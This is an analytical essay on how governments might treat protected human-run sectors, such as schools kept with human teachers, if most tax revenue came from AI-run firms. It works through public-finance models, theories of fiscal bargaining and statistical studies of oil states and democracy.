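# State dependence on AI tax revenue and the future of protected human-run sectors

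## The argument and the terms it uses

Most governments draw much of their revenue from taxes on what their citizens earn and spend. If AI systems come to do most of the work in many firms, and those firms grow much faster than the rest of the economy, a government could get most of its revenue from them and rather little from its citizens' wages. Researchers in economics and AI safety have begun to ask how such a government would treat its people. A narrower question is whether it would continue to fund and defend the activities that the country has chosen to keep human-run.

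The AI-run economy is the firms and activities in which AI systems do most of the work and make most day-to-day decisions. A protected human sector is an activity that a country keeps in human hands even though AI could do it more cheaply, and the shield is the set of laws, subsidies and public purchases that keeps the sector going. A government's tax base is the income, spending or property that it taxes. Its fiscal dependence on a sector is the share of revenue it would lose if that sector shrank, left or stopped paying.

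### A school with human teachers

AI tutors might come to teach reading and arithmetic in an ordinary town school as well as human teachers do, on every test the education ministry uses, at a fraction of the cost. Parents and legislators might still decide that children should learn from people, so the state would pay the teachers' salaries and perhaps also forbid schools to replace them. Market prices would favor the AI tutors, though, and legislators would have to approve the money again every year. As AI tutoring became cheaper, the premium for a human lesson would grow even if no teacher got a raise. The question of whether to keep paying it would come up at each budget, even if nobody disliked teachers.

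Economists call this kind of arrangement a soft budget constraint. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, János Kornai (1986) explained that the constraint softens when the strict link between an organisation's spending and its earnings loosens because another institution, typically a paternalistic state, will pay the excess. The support can come as subsidies, tax exemptions or soft credit. Kornai was writing mainly about firms and considered softness a fault because it makes them less responsive to prices and wastes resources. In a protected human sector, the softness is deliberate because the country has decided to bear the loss.

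Kornai held that the more likely outside rescue seems to the people concerned, the softer the budget constraint. Decades later, Kornai (2014) added in *The soft budget constraint* that single bailouts do not produce this softness, which develops once people come to expect rescue. A shield also depends on expectations, so it can start to fail before any parliament repeals it. If students doubt that the state will still be paying human teachers in ten years, fewer of them will train as teachers, and the ministry can then cite a real shortage when it proposes the AI tutors.

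### Why governments might need their citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the general form of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments serve people partly because citizens can steer them openly, for instance by voting, and partly because governments depend on citizens to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and comply with the law without constant force. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it, but AI could weaken it. If AI systems perform a large portion of labour and innovation, they reason, those systems will also generate a large fraction of output and therefore of tax revenue. The state then has less need to nurture its citizens' skills, and society might begin to lose "one of the major drivers of civic participation and democracy".

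In their summary, they write more bluntly that states relying mainly on taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive" to ensure that citizens have representation. The cautious version is better supported, since taxation is only one of the pressures they list and elections do not disappear when the source of revenue changes. Both versions concern representation and investment in people. A longer argument is needed to establish whether a government would keep paying for human-run schools.

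### Five links

That longer argument runs as follows.

1. The AI-run economy outgrows the human-run one.
2. Public revenue comes mainly from the AI-run economy.
3. The government's budget interest follows the revenue.
4. The government's commitment to the shield weakens.
5. The government cuts the shield, or keeps it on terms that give people no influence.

The first step in the argument is that AI-run sectors grow, which is less certain than it looks. AI has to be cheaper or better across a wide range of work, and buyers have to spend what they save on more AI-run output. When past gains in farming and manufacturing made food and goods cheaper, people spent a larger share of their income on services. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because firms can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power, and because companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to those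 that do not. This step needs only their milder scenario, in which people stay prosperous or even grow richer while labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

The revenue link holds only if taxes reach the new income. Replacing workers with AI cuts the payroll taxes that employers pay, and according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that money generally funds workers' own retirement and healthcare, so those programmes lose income just as more people need them. It is far from clear that taxes on AI firms would replace the lost revenue. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers an economy in which income moves from labour to the owners of capital and intellectual property, who may be abroad, and leaves open which tax base could still reach it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, which favours taxing AI use, that multinational companies already move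 intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. If AI firms do the same on a larger scale, the government never comes to depend on their taxes, but it has less revenue and the school still loses its funding.

Tax records can also understate a government's dependence on AI firms. A citizen who buys groceries with a public allowance pays sales tax on them, and the treasury records it as a tax on citizens. If AI firms' taxes paid for the allowance, the government actually depends on the firms for that revenue.

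By budget interest I<br>

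## How the tax base would shift towards AI-run firms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich. Their taxes averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest level on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). In 2023, the latest year with a full breakdown, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of the average member's tax revenue. Social security contributions, which employers and workers mostly pay as a share of wages, supplied 25.5%. Taxes on consumption supplied 31.2% and taxes on company profits 11.9%. Property taxes made up most of the rest.

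The mix varies a good deal. Denmark gets 57% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and almost nothing from social contributions, while Slovakia gets 11% from the first and 43% from the second, but both countries' revenue depends on people having jobs. Only five members get more than a fifth of their revenue from company profits. The United States federal government relies on labour taxes more than most, partly because the country is the only member without a value-added tax, a general sales tax. The research organisation RAND, in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), puts labour taxes at two thirds of federal revenue. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in the Brookings Institution article *The future of tax policy* (2026), put them at about three quarters, but their count appears to include tax on retirement income.

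Labour taxes have so far gained ground, which suggests that AI firms are not yet replacing workers as a source of revenue. Between 2023 and 2024, personal income tax grew as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 OECD members with early figures, and social contributions grew in 26. The OECD's *Tax revenue context* (2026), which also covers some non-members, reports that company tax fell as a share of GDP in 22 countries and rose in 17. Company tax grew from 8 or 9% of members' revenue before 2003 to 11.9% in 2023, but most of that rise came before the current wave of AI investment.

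Higher profits do not guarantee higher tax revenue. The Economist, in an article the Hindustan Times also published as *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch*, reported that American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year while taxes on those profits collapsed, partly because a change in the law lets firms write off more of their investment.

### Why labour taxes run out

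Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give the fullest theoretical treatment of this shift in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They examine which taxes could still raise money as machines become able to do nearly all valuable work, starting with the tax on wages.

Their economy divides its output between workers and the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings and computing hardware. Capital receives a share α and labour receives the rest, 1 − α, so the advance of AI appears as a rise in α. A government cannot collect more from wages than the wages themselves, which already limits labour taxes to 1 − α of output. The true limit is lower, because people work less as the tax rate climbs. Korinek and Lockwood measure that response with a number, ε: the larger it is, the more hours people withdraw when their take-home pay falls. Fewer hours mean less output, but they also make the remaining hours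 scarcer and better paid, which softens the loss. Putting these effects together, the most that a labour tax can raise is

R_max / Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where Y is output. The tax rate that achieves it is 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the revenue-maximising rate is about 77% when labour earns 60% of output, and it raises 46% of output. When labour earns 10%, the revenue-maximising rate is 95%, but it raises only 9.5% of output. At a labour share of 1%, even a rate above 99% raises only about 1%. As α approaches one, workers' hours hardly matter to production, so the revenue-maximising rate climbs towards 100%, but revenue still falls to zero.

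The result concerns revenue as a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood note in a footnote that total wages could still rise in absolute terms if AI makes the economy much larger. A government could then collect more from labour than it does today, even as labour taxes fell to a tiny share of output.

### Consumption taxes first, then taxes on AI capital

Korinek and Lockwood argue that a consumption tax should become the main source of revenue in what they call the first stage, when workers produce less and less but people still do nearly all the consuming. They start from the equivalence between a constant consumption tax and a wage tax combined with a one-off levy on the wealth people held when the consumption tax began. A household with 100 can buy 80 worth of goods whether the government takes 20 beforehand or charges a 25% tax on purchases. The consumption tax still works when wages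 disappear because it applies to spending whatever the source of the money.

A tax on the ordinary return to capital would reach the same owners, but it discourages saving and so slows investment. A steady consumption tax doesn't affect the choice between spending now and spending later. Consumption taxes have practical limits, though, because people can evade them or do more for themselves at home to avoid buying taxed services. Korinek and Lockwood accept that some tax on capital becomes worthwhile once consumption taxes reach those limits. They calculate that replacing all the taxes American governments now collect would take a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

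In the earlier example, the shopper's public allowance comes from AI firms' taxes. Suppose the government raises 100 from these firms and pays it to citizens, who spend all of it in shops under the 25% tax. The shops keep 80 and the treasury takes back 20. Total tax revenue is now 120, including 20 from consumers, but all of it would disappear if the AI firms stopped paying. The same is true of the income tax paid by a human teacher whose state salary is funded by AI taxes.

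Governments already collect tax on money they have paid out. The OECD (2025) found that tax on pensions and social transfers made up 29.6% of personal income tax in Italy and more than 20% in Denmark, Finland and Portugal. That category includes occupational pensions, so only part of this tax is public money returning to the government, but tax totals alone don't show that any of it is.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage is more speculative. AI systems, or a handful of owners who already have everything they want, hold the capital and reinvest nearly all its output in data centres, power plants and whatever else the systems pursue. Consumption taxes then miss most of the economy because little of the output is sold to consumers, so the government has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves a smaller tree for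 later. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%, regardless of the AI systems' goals or productivity. If capital grows 20% a year and people trade present for future consumption in a different but plausible way, the best rate is about 11%.

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, people's consumption equals the tax revenue, so the whole population lives on what the government takes from AI. This is the extreme case of fiscal dependence. People do well in it because Korinek and Lockwood assume a planner whose only aim is people's welfare, so their model doesn't show whether a real government in that position would behave the same way.

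### Will labour's share fall at all?

This shift depends on labour's share of income falling a long way, and some analysts doubt that it will. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that workers who lose jobs to AI will move into new occupations, as workers displaced by earlier machines did. It puts labour's share of American income at 57% in 2023, within a range of roughly 57 to 64% since the 1950s. ITIF calculates that for tax revenue to stay below its starting level of $4.7 trillion, labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and then keep falling to roughly 21% by the tenth year. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1% a year.

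The historical record is a fair point, and the calculation is cautious in one respect, since it counts no extra tax on the profits that replace wages. But ITIF sets a low bar. When labour's share holds steady, revenue in its model grows from $4.7 trillion to about $4.9 trillion in one year, a rate of a little over 4%, which must include inflation. If the economy grew at that rate for ten years and the government still collected $4.7 trillion, its revenue would have fallen by about a third relative to the economy, while its salaries and pensions would cost more. The 2023 share is also at the bottom of ITIF's range.

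Korinek and Lockwood, by contrast, point to the decline in labour's share of income over recent decades and say that many economists expect AI to speed it up. They note in their technical paper, however, that demand for some human-made goods and services may survive even if machines become extremely capable. Korinek had an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, when the Brookings article appeared, and The Economist now describes him as "of Anthropic".

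The two camps disagree about whether any essential work will remain that only people can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses both cases. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit overall growth as AI output rises. Workers move into them, their pay rises, and labour's share settles above zero. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls to zero and the income goes to whoever owns the hardware that AI runs on. Past technologies all left some essential tasks to people, so ITIF's history does not establish whether AI will do the same. Even a moderate decline in labour's share would hurt in either case. The Economist calculated how a ten-point fall would affect different countries. According to the Hindustan Times version, Italy's budget deficit could more than double as a share of GDP,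 while Australia and South Korea, which tax capital relatively heavily, would fare fairly well.

RAND's estimates for US federal revenue depend on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI firms can charge monopoly prices. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), a blog summary of RAND's brief, gives the results for a 10% employment shock. If the workers find new jobs, revenue rises by 1.0% of GDP with monopoly pricing and by 0.7% with cheap AI. If they do not, it falls by 1.3% with monopoly pricing and by 1.6% with cheap AI. RAND presents these as extreme end points. In the cheap-AI case, competition drives the price of AI down to its running cost, so AI firms earn little profit to tax and the savings go to customers.

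Tax revenue also depends on who receives the gains from AI. *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026), an article in the Russian trade outlet CNews, reports on a study by economists at Harvard and Brookings that includes a scenario in which AI mainly benefits high earners. Federal revenue rises in that scenario because the top fifth of households pay an average federal tax rate of about 26%, compared with 21% for all households. Revenue falls when income moves from wages into lightly taxed company profits, and falls further when those profits leave the country.

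### A worked illustration

This example shows how quickly tax revenue could shift if the AI-run economy outgrew the rest. Both growth rates are assumptions, not predictions. Human-run output starts at 90, grows by 1% a year and is taxed at 30%. AI-run output starts at 10, grows by 15% a year and is taxed at 20%, since most countries tax profits more lightly than wages. The government also pays a subsidy worth 5% of human-run output, which represents its protection of human-run sectors.

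| Year | Human-run output | AI-run output | AI's share of revenue | Subsidy as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 7% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 110 | 164 | 50% | 8.4% |
| 30 | 121 | 662 | 78% | 3.6% |
| 40 | 134 | 2,679 | 93% | 1.2% |

In this example, the human-run economy grows by almost half over forty years, but its share of government revenue falls to 7%. The subsidy that shields it also takes a falling share of revenue, reaching 1.2% in year 40. By then the government could easily afford to keep the shield, but it could also lose the whole human-run economy without much damage to its budget, which removes one reason for keeping it. We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these would matter more to a real government. If the subsidy had to grow as fast as the whole economy, because teachers' pay must keep up with incomes elsewhere, it would take 22% of revenue in year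 40.

The result depends mostly on how fast the AI-run economy grows. Growth of 15% a year for forty years would multiply AI-run output by 268, which is a demanding assumption for any sector. At 8% a year, AI-run firms would not supply half of revenue until about year 39.

Even if AI firms moved much of their profit abroad, the lower effective tax rate would delay the shift less than one might expect. In the worked example, if half of the AI firms' taxable income escaped abroad, the government would in effect collect 10% of their output instead of 20%, and they would reach half of revenue only about five years later. Countries without leading AI firms of their own are the most exposed. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues warn that a government loses all taxing rights on profits that go to companies headquartered elsewhere. They simulated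 an average OECD country under six scenarios and found that ten-year revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15% lower.

### Giving up one protected activity

The totals do not show what a finance ministry would gain by letting AI take over a particular protected activity. For that, take one unit of human-run output, say one dollar's worth. While people do the work, the government collects 30 cents in tax and pays 5 cents in subsidy, so it is 25 cents better off. If AI firms take the work over, the subsidy ends and the government collects 20% of whatever they produce. With output growing by a fraction g, the handover adds revenue only if

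0.20 × (1 + g) > 0.30 − 0.05

which means that output must rise by more than 25%.

This condition is hard to meet, because output here means money the government can tax. If AI does the same work for a tenth of the price and customers buy the same amount, taxable output falls by 90%. Customers would have to buy more than twelve times as much for tax revenue to rise.

Supporting people who lose their jobs raises the threshold, the increase in output the government needs to break even. Every cent of support per dollar of former output adds five percentage points, so support of 10 cents would raise the threshold from 25% to 75%. In the simulation by Ieong and colleagues, support for displaced workers increased the worst ten-year loss from 15% to 28%. Profits that leave the country also raise the threshold. If the government could collect only 10% of AI-run output, that output would have to rise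 by 150%. New jobs lower the threshold. If the displaced workers soon produced half as much as before in unsubsidised work, taxed at 30%, the government would gain from the handover even if the activity itself shrank by almost half.

The size of the subsidy matters most. At 10% of output the threshold disappears, because the government then nets 20 cents from the human-run activity, the same as from an equal amount of AI-run output. With a larger subsidy, the government gains from switching to AI even if output shrinks. The subsidy for the town school with human teachers is far larger, since the state pays the whole salary. It gets perhaps 30 cents of each dollar back in tax, so a dollar of human teaching costs it 70 cents. AI tutors at a tenth of the price would cost 10 cents and return 2. The budget would gain 62 cents per dollar before any support for the displaced teachers, so the 25%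 threshold does not protect activities that governments fund outright.

AI's share of total revenue does not affect these calculations. With the same tax rates, subsidy and g, the result is the same in year 0 and year 40, so growing dependence on AI firms does not by itself make a handover more profitable. It does make a mistake less dangerous to the state's finances. In year 0 of the example, the human-run economy's taxes, less the subsidy, are worth 78% of all government revenue, and a ministry that misjudged g across that whole economy could bankrupt the state. By year 40, that share is less than 6%.

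## Theories of why governments serve those who fund them

Governments already fund schools that lose them money, so budget concerns cannot fully explain what they protect. Historians, economists and political scientists have offered several other explanations of why rulers look after the people they rule. These bear on the third and fourth links of the argument, which lead from the source of a government's revenue to its commitment to the shield.

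### Rulers who needed money

One old explanation is that people got a say in government because rulers needed their money, an exchange political scientists call a fiscal bargain. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the historical sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) described how this happened in Europe. After about 1400, princes wanted larger and more permanent armies, so they had to take men, food and money from the people of their territories. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative institutions, which limited what later rulers could do. British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and taxes rarely fell back after a war.

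Tilly's mechanism depends on rulers having to get the means of war from their own people. He noticed that this became less true in the twentieth century, when the United States and the Soviet Union armed their client states. Such a state could neglect war making, put its effort into collecting revenue or subduing rivals at home, and still survive. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI firms and used AI systems in its army would be in a similar position, because ordinary people would have little they could withhold from it.

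In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that English monarchs conceded more than French ones because they were in a weaker bargaining position. *Building Leviathan* (2002) applies similar reasoning to developing countries today and treats taxation as supporting both representation and a capable state.

Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, rejects this history. In her account, the English Parliament grew out of royal strength. Thirteenth-century kings ordered nobles to attend and penalised those who stayed away; attendance became a right only much later. Kings also told towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities, which then had to pay whatever the representatives had agreed. Because the king could already tax his most powerful subjects, they had a reason to organise and limit what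 he took. Where rulers could not tax the nobility, parliaments declined. She adds that when American colonists demanded representation in return for taxes, the result was a revolution, not a bargain with Britain. *No Taxation without Administration* likewise shows how a tax-funded state could have arisen without concessions to an armed or restive public, solely because the Crown got better at assessing its subjects' wealth.

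The two histories have different implications for a state that depends on AI taxes. If Tilly and Levi are right, citizens who pay little tax no longer have what they once traded for a political voice. If Boucoyannis is right, they never made that trade, and parliaments are strong because powerful people pay the taxes that parliaments set. Heavy taxes on AI firms would then keep a legislature important, but the firms would have the strongest reason to be active in it. Boucoyannis allows, however, that bargaining may matter once a parliament exists, as one does in every democracy today.

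Neither history offers much evidence about human-run schools in particular. A fiscal bargain gives citizens a say in government, and they could use it to demand cheaper AI schools.

### What a taxpayer can withhold

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled the fiscal bargain formally, with the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind. In their model, taxpayers care about public policy as well as money, and some can move their assets out of the tax collector's reach. The government can make taxpayers more willing to pay by giving way on policy. It gains most by giving way to those who would otherwise withdraw the most, so citizens with more mobile assets can get better bargains. Bates and Lien offer this as an explanation of how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over public policy, and of the origins and limits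 of democracy.

A small calculation shows how far this can depart from counting who pays most. Suppose AI firms would move 30% of their taxable income abroad if the government kept a rule they disliked. Citizens would withhold only 2% of theirs, by working less or evading tax, if the government dropped it. The revenue at stake for each group is its share of the total multiplied by the fraction it would withdraw. The two amounts are equal when

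0.30 × s = 0.02 × (1 − s)

where s is the AI firms' share of revenue. The solution is 6.25%. Above that, keeping the rule costs the treasury more than dropping it. AI firms were already past that point at the start of the worked example, with 7% of revenue. If the firms could withdraw only 2%, like the citizens, they would have to supply half of revenue to have as much influence.

I would not rely on the 30% figure. An AI company seems unlikely to leave a country because one town's school has human teachers. A firm that sells AI tutors wants the school's contract, which it can't win by leaving. Firms can shift profits abroad while still selling at home, but a firm that has already done so has no taxable income left to threaten to move. Data centres are also hard to move once built next to a power station. AI firms' influence therefore depends on how much tax they still pay but could easily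 stop paying.

Concentration makes the threat stronger. A few large firms can agree on what they want, while each of a million citizens bears the full burden of organising for a millionth of the benefit. Troeger (2012) finds that concentrated ownership also makes capital more mobile in practice, which lowers the tax rate governments charge. Silve claims in *Democratic spillovers* that countries democratised only when representative bodies spoke for the owners of the more mobile asset. In an AI-run economy, those owners would be the shareholders of AI firms, and most other people would own little except labour that employers no longer needed.

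### A ruler with a stake in output

Rulers can also have a reason to help people who cannot leave, because they profit from those people's prosperity. The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) begins with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, but a ruler who stays gains more by taking a regular share, which leaves people a reason to produce more, and by providing order and other public goods that raise their output. Olson called a ruler's stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest.

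He also worked out how much such a ruler would spend. Let t be the share of any extra income that the ruler collects, and ΔY the rise in national income that one more dollar of public spending brings about. The ruler stops spending when

t × ΔY = 1

or, in words, when the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar in tax. A ruler who collects a third of extra income stops when a dollar of spending adds three dollars to national income. More spending would still benefit the country, but the ruler would lose money on it.

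This condition is a serious problem for the argument about the shield, because it doesn't include the ruler's dependence on a sector. Suppose that a dollar spent on training nurses adds four dollars to what they produce, taxed at 30%. The treasury gets back $1.20 whether human-run work supplies 93% of revenue or 7%, so a ruler who cared only about money would pay for the training in both cases.

Much of the shield also fails this condition from the start. A human teacher's salary costs the treasury more than it returns in tax, and if AI tutors teach equally well, paying it adds nothing to the pupils' later earnings. Olson's ruler would therefore stop paying human teachers as soon as the tutors were good enough, even if AI firms did not yet provide most of the tax revenue. The financial reason to employ teachers would already be gone, so a later change in who pays the taxes could not remove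 it. A government that goes on paying them must have some other motive, such as votes or a belief that people should teach children.

Dependence on AI revenue therefore matters only if something else changes with it, most likely the tax rate. Voters like tax cuts, and a government rich in AI revenue could afford to reduce the tax on human-run work from 30% to 5%, though it would not have to. At 5%, a dollar of public spending on that work would have to add $20 of output to pay for itself, instead of $3.33. Rasmusen (2000) argues more generally that very low tax rates give a ruler bad incentives, because a ruler with no stake in growth would enrich himself in other ways, such as seizing property.

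A limited budget could also turn a government away from human-run work. As *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* explains, every government has to choose between productive investment and transfers to particular groups. It also has to choose among productive investments. Suppose a dollar spent on power lines for data centres adds $10 to AI-run output, which is taxed at 20%, so the treasury gets back $2, while a dollar spent on training nurses brings back more than $1 but less than $2. A government that can borrow freely will do both, but one with only a dollar will build the lines. AI revenue enlarges the budget, so the shortage of money should ease as dependence grows, but shortages of electricity, land or competent officials might not.

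AI firms might also lobby against the shield. Olson calculated that a group earning 1% of national income bears only 1% of any general loss it causes, so it gains by lobbying for favours until the loss is a hundred times what it receives. By the same rule, AI firms earning half of national income would stop when the loss reached twice their gain. This suggests that size would make them more careful, but only if they share in the loss. If ending the shield hurt only teachers and human-run firms, AI firms would bear none of the loss, however large they were. Protected groups can lobby too, and they have more at stake in any one subsidy.

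Finally, a government might have more revenue than it wants. It would then care little about either the $1.20 from the nurses or the cost of the shield, which fell to 1.2% of revenue in the worked example, so the result would be neglect rather than attack. Olson gave a reason to doubt that rulers ever reach this point, because they also want military power, prestige and territory, which cost far more than palaces.

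A voting majority has reason to tax less than an autocrat because its members also earn income in the market, so taxes that shrink the economy reduce both their earnings and the revenue they can collect. In Olson's example, an autocrat whose revenue-maximising tax rate is one half raises taxes until the last dollar collected reduces national income by $2. A majority that earns three fifths of national income, and takes a further fifth in transfers, stops raising taxes when that loss reaches $1.25. Olson and Martin McGuire proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself and provides the ideal amount of public goods.

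If wages dwindle and few people own shares in AI firms, the majority loses that reason to limit taxes. Like an autocrat, it would then have an interest in taxing AI firms as heavily as it could and spending the money on itself. This ought to worry the firms more than the public. It would help protected human-run sectors only slightly, because a voter without children at the town school might prefer to receive the teachers' salaries as cash.

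### When owners can decline to invest

Owners of capital can influence a government without threatening or lobbying it, or even intending to influence it. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that market economies punish many reforms automatically. When a new law lowers the return owners expect, they invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government.

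Jobs are an essential part of Lindblom's mechanism. If AI does most of the work, few people lose their jobs when a company decides not to build a data centre. Voters would instead feel the loss through smaller allowances and poorer services, because the government would collect less tax. The mechanism would therefore stay as strong in a country whose citizens lived on transfers from AI taxes, but might weaken in one where they still had other income.

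Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a formal model to examine this kind of claim in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government can redistribute a great deal without reducing investment if it taxes the profits that owners consume and spares the profits they invest. A 25% profits tax with an immediate write-off for new investment does this. An owner who invests $100 saves $25 in tax that year, so he puts in only $75 of his own money. If the investment pays $110 a year later, the government takes a quarter and leaves him $82.50. He still earns 10% on his $75, the same return as without the tax.

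Przeworski and Wallerstein also found that investment can fall when owners expect a higher tax, since anyone who invests before the increase gets the smaller write-off and then pays the higher tax. In an AI-run economy at Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, when owners reinvest nearly everything, a tax that spares investment would preserve growth but collect almost none of the revenue meant to pay for the shield.

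Owners can also invest somewhere else. Troeger notes that nearly all OECD countries have lifted their legal limits on moving capital, but that politicians cannot necessarily cut spending when taxes on mobile capital bring in less, because they would lose support. They have to balance the risk of losing capital against the risk of losing support. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, doubt the common claim that competition for mobile capital keeps governments in line everywhere. A country with little to offer AI firms may simply give up trying to attract them.

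A government that depended on AI investment would have reason to protect human-run sectors with subsidies rather than prohibitions. A law that forbids schools to replace their teachers takes a market away from AI firms and lowers their expected return. If the state instead pays teachers' salaries from a tax on owners' consumption, this does not affect the return on new AI investment. However, subsidies must be approved again in every budget, while a prohibition stays in force until someone repeals it.

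### Promises that outlast the need for them

A government that can afford to protect human-run sectors, and sincerely promises to do so, may still abandon them later. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2000) centres on this commitment problem. Nineteenth-century elites feared revolution and could have tried to calm the poor with transfers, but the poor had no reason to believe the transfers would continue once the danger had passed. Giving them the vote solved the problem because it gave them some control over future taxes and transfers. On this view, a promised transfer lasts only as long as its recipients can punish whoever tries to end it.

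Olson similarly argued that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible because no judge in the country can overrule the autocrat. For rich democracies, Acemoglu describes an arrangement in which society accepts high taxes as long as the government spends enough of the money on public goods. Citizens enforce that arrangement partly through their willingness to pay taxes. If AI firms paid the taxes, the firms' willingness would matter more, and they might care little about how well local schools teach.

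Teachers and parents who wanted to hold a government to its promise could vote, strike or revolt. A strike has little effect if AI tutors can take over the classes the next morning, and revolt becomes harder if AI systems do much of the work of soldiers and police. Of the three, only voting does not depend directly on people's usefulness.

### Are votes enough?

Many people would object to this whole argument that votes are enough to make governments serve their citizens. Elected governments already pay pensions to retired people and provide services to people who pay little tax, because both groups vote. Politicians want revenue because it helps them win elections. Keeping human teachers could cost a government with abundant AI revenue a small part of its income, so a politician who proposed getting rid of them would risk losing votes for very little gain.

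I think this reply defeats the simplest version of the argument, in which a democracy gradually stops serving its citizens merely because their taxes matter less. But pensions are a weaker precedent than they look, because today's workers vote for pensions they expect to draw themselves, whereas only some voters will ever teach in a school or send a child to one. Voters can preserve the shield if they want it, but they may want it less as AI services improve.

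The counter-reply, in line with Kulveit and colleagues, is that the vote itself depended on people being useful as workers and soldiers. Olson's history of democracy supports a similar view. He argued that democracy emerges when no leader is strong enough to overpower the others, as in England in 1689, after civil wars with no lasting winner. Each group's best option was then to share power in a parliament. He suggested that excluded groups later won the vote because those who already had it gained from dealing with them and would have lost a lot by trying to suppress them. AI could weaken both reasons if employers needed fewer people and suppression became easier.

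Theorists disagree about how much popular revolt mattered. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave up power because they faced a credible threat of revolution. Olson thought people seldom overthrow a ruler just because they would be better off without him, since each rebel takes the full risk for a tiny share of the gain. If Olson is right, ordinary people would lose less from AI making revolt harder than Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies. In that case, the greater danger would be that one company or government got so far ahead in AI that its rivals could no longer check it.

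The conditions that produced democracy may not be the ones that sustain it. Boucoyannis makes this distinction about parliaments, which emerged for different reasons than they survived. An established democracy has courts, rival parties, election officials and an army used to obeying civilians, and someone who wanted to end elections would have to overcome all of them. These institutions might still not last forever without the conditions that produced them, and the theories include no estimate of how long they would last.

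### Hostility or indifference

These theories give no reason to expect a government to turn against protections for human-run sectors just because AI firms pay most of its taxes. Something else would have to cause that. For example, AI firms might want to end a particular prohibition and be able to withdraw enough taxable income to sway the government, or electricity might become so scarce that human-run businesses and data centres had to compete for it.

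It would take much less to make a government indifferent to human-run work. A government that has cut taxes on its citizens' earnings gains little from such work, and one with plenty of revenue loses little by paying for it. I think indifference is the likelier result, but it would still leave the school at risk. A company that sells AI tutors has a reason to lobby at every budget, and an indifferent finance ministry has no reason of its own to argue back. The teachers would then depend on enough parents caring about the issue to vote on it.

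## Statistical studies of oil states and democracy

No government yet lives mainly on taxes from AI firms, so researchers can test these theories only on governments that stopped needing their citizens' money for some other reason. Oil states are the obvious group. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy observed that a state receiving large payments from abroad can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes it independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Scholars call such a country a rentier state because it lives on rents, meaning income beyond what it takes to make an activity worth doing, such as most of the price of cheaply pumped oil. In their 2021 survey *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner recount how later writers reduced the idea to "no representation without taxation," a reversal of the old slogan.

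The resource curse is the broader claim that oil and minerals make countries less democratic or worse governed. For thirty years the evidence for it came mostly from case studies of the Middle East. Nearly every government there had been authoritarian since independence, so nobody could tell whether the cause was oil or something else the countries had in common, such as religion or colonial history.

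### A worldwide comparison

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each country a score for every year, from 0 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy, and measured its oil by the value of its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP. His equation was, in shortened form,

Regime = 0.253 × Regime five years earlier − 0.0346 × Oil + 0.922 × ln(Income) + other terms

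where income is GDP per person. The other terms cover mineral exports, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD and the year. Including the earlier score means that the equation explains changes over five years and allows for some of each country's history.

The estimate implies that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth around 45% of GDP, would lose about 1.5 points on the democracy scale. An increase of 14 percentage points in that share, one standard deviation, would lower the score by about half a point.

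New oil also makes a country richer, which raises its democracy score. Suppose a country of 20 million people has an income of $1,720 per person, the average in Ross's sample, and starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Its GDP rises from $34.4 billion to $44.4 billion, and oil is now 22.5% of it. The oil term lowers the score by 0.78 points and the income term raises it by 0.24, for a net fall of 0.54. Ross calculated that the same oil field would lower the score by 0.93 points in a country with an income of $800 per person, but by only 0.16 in one with $8,000.

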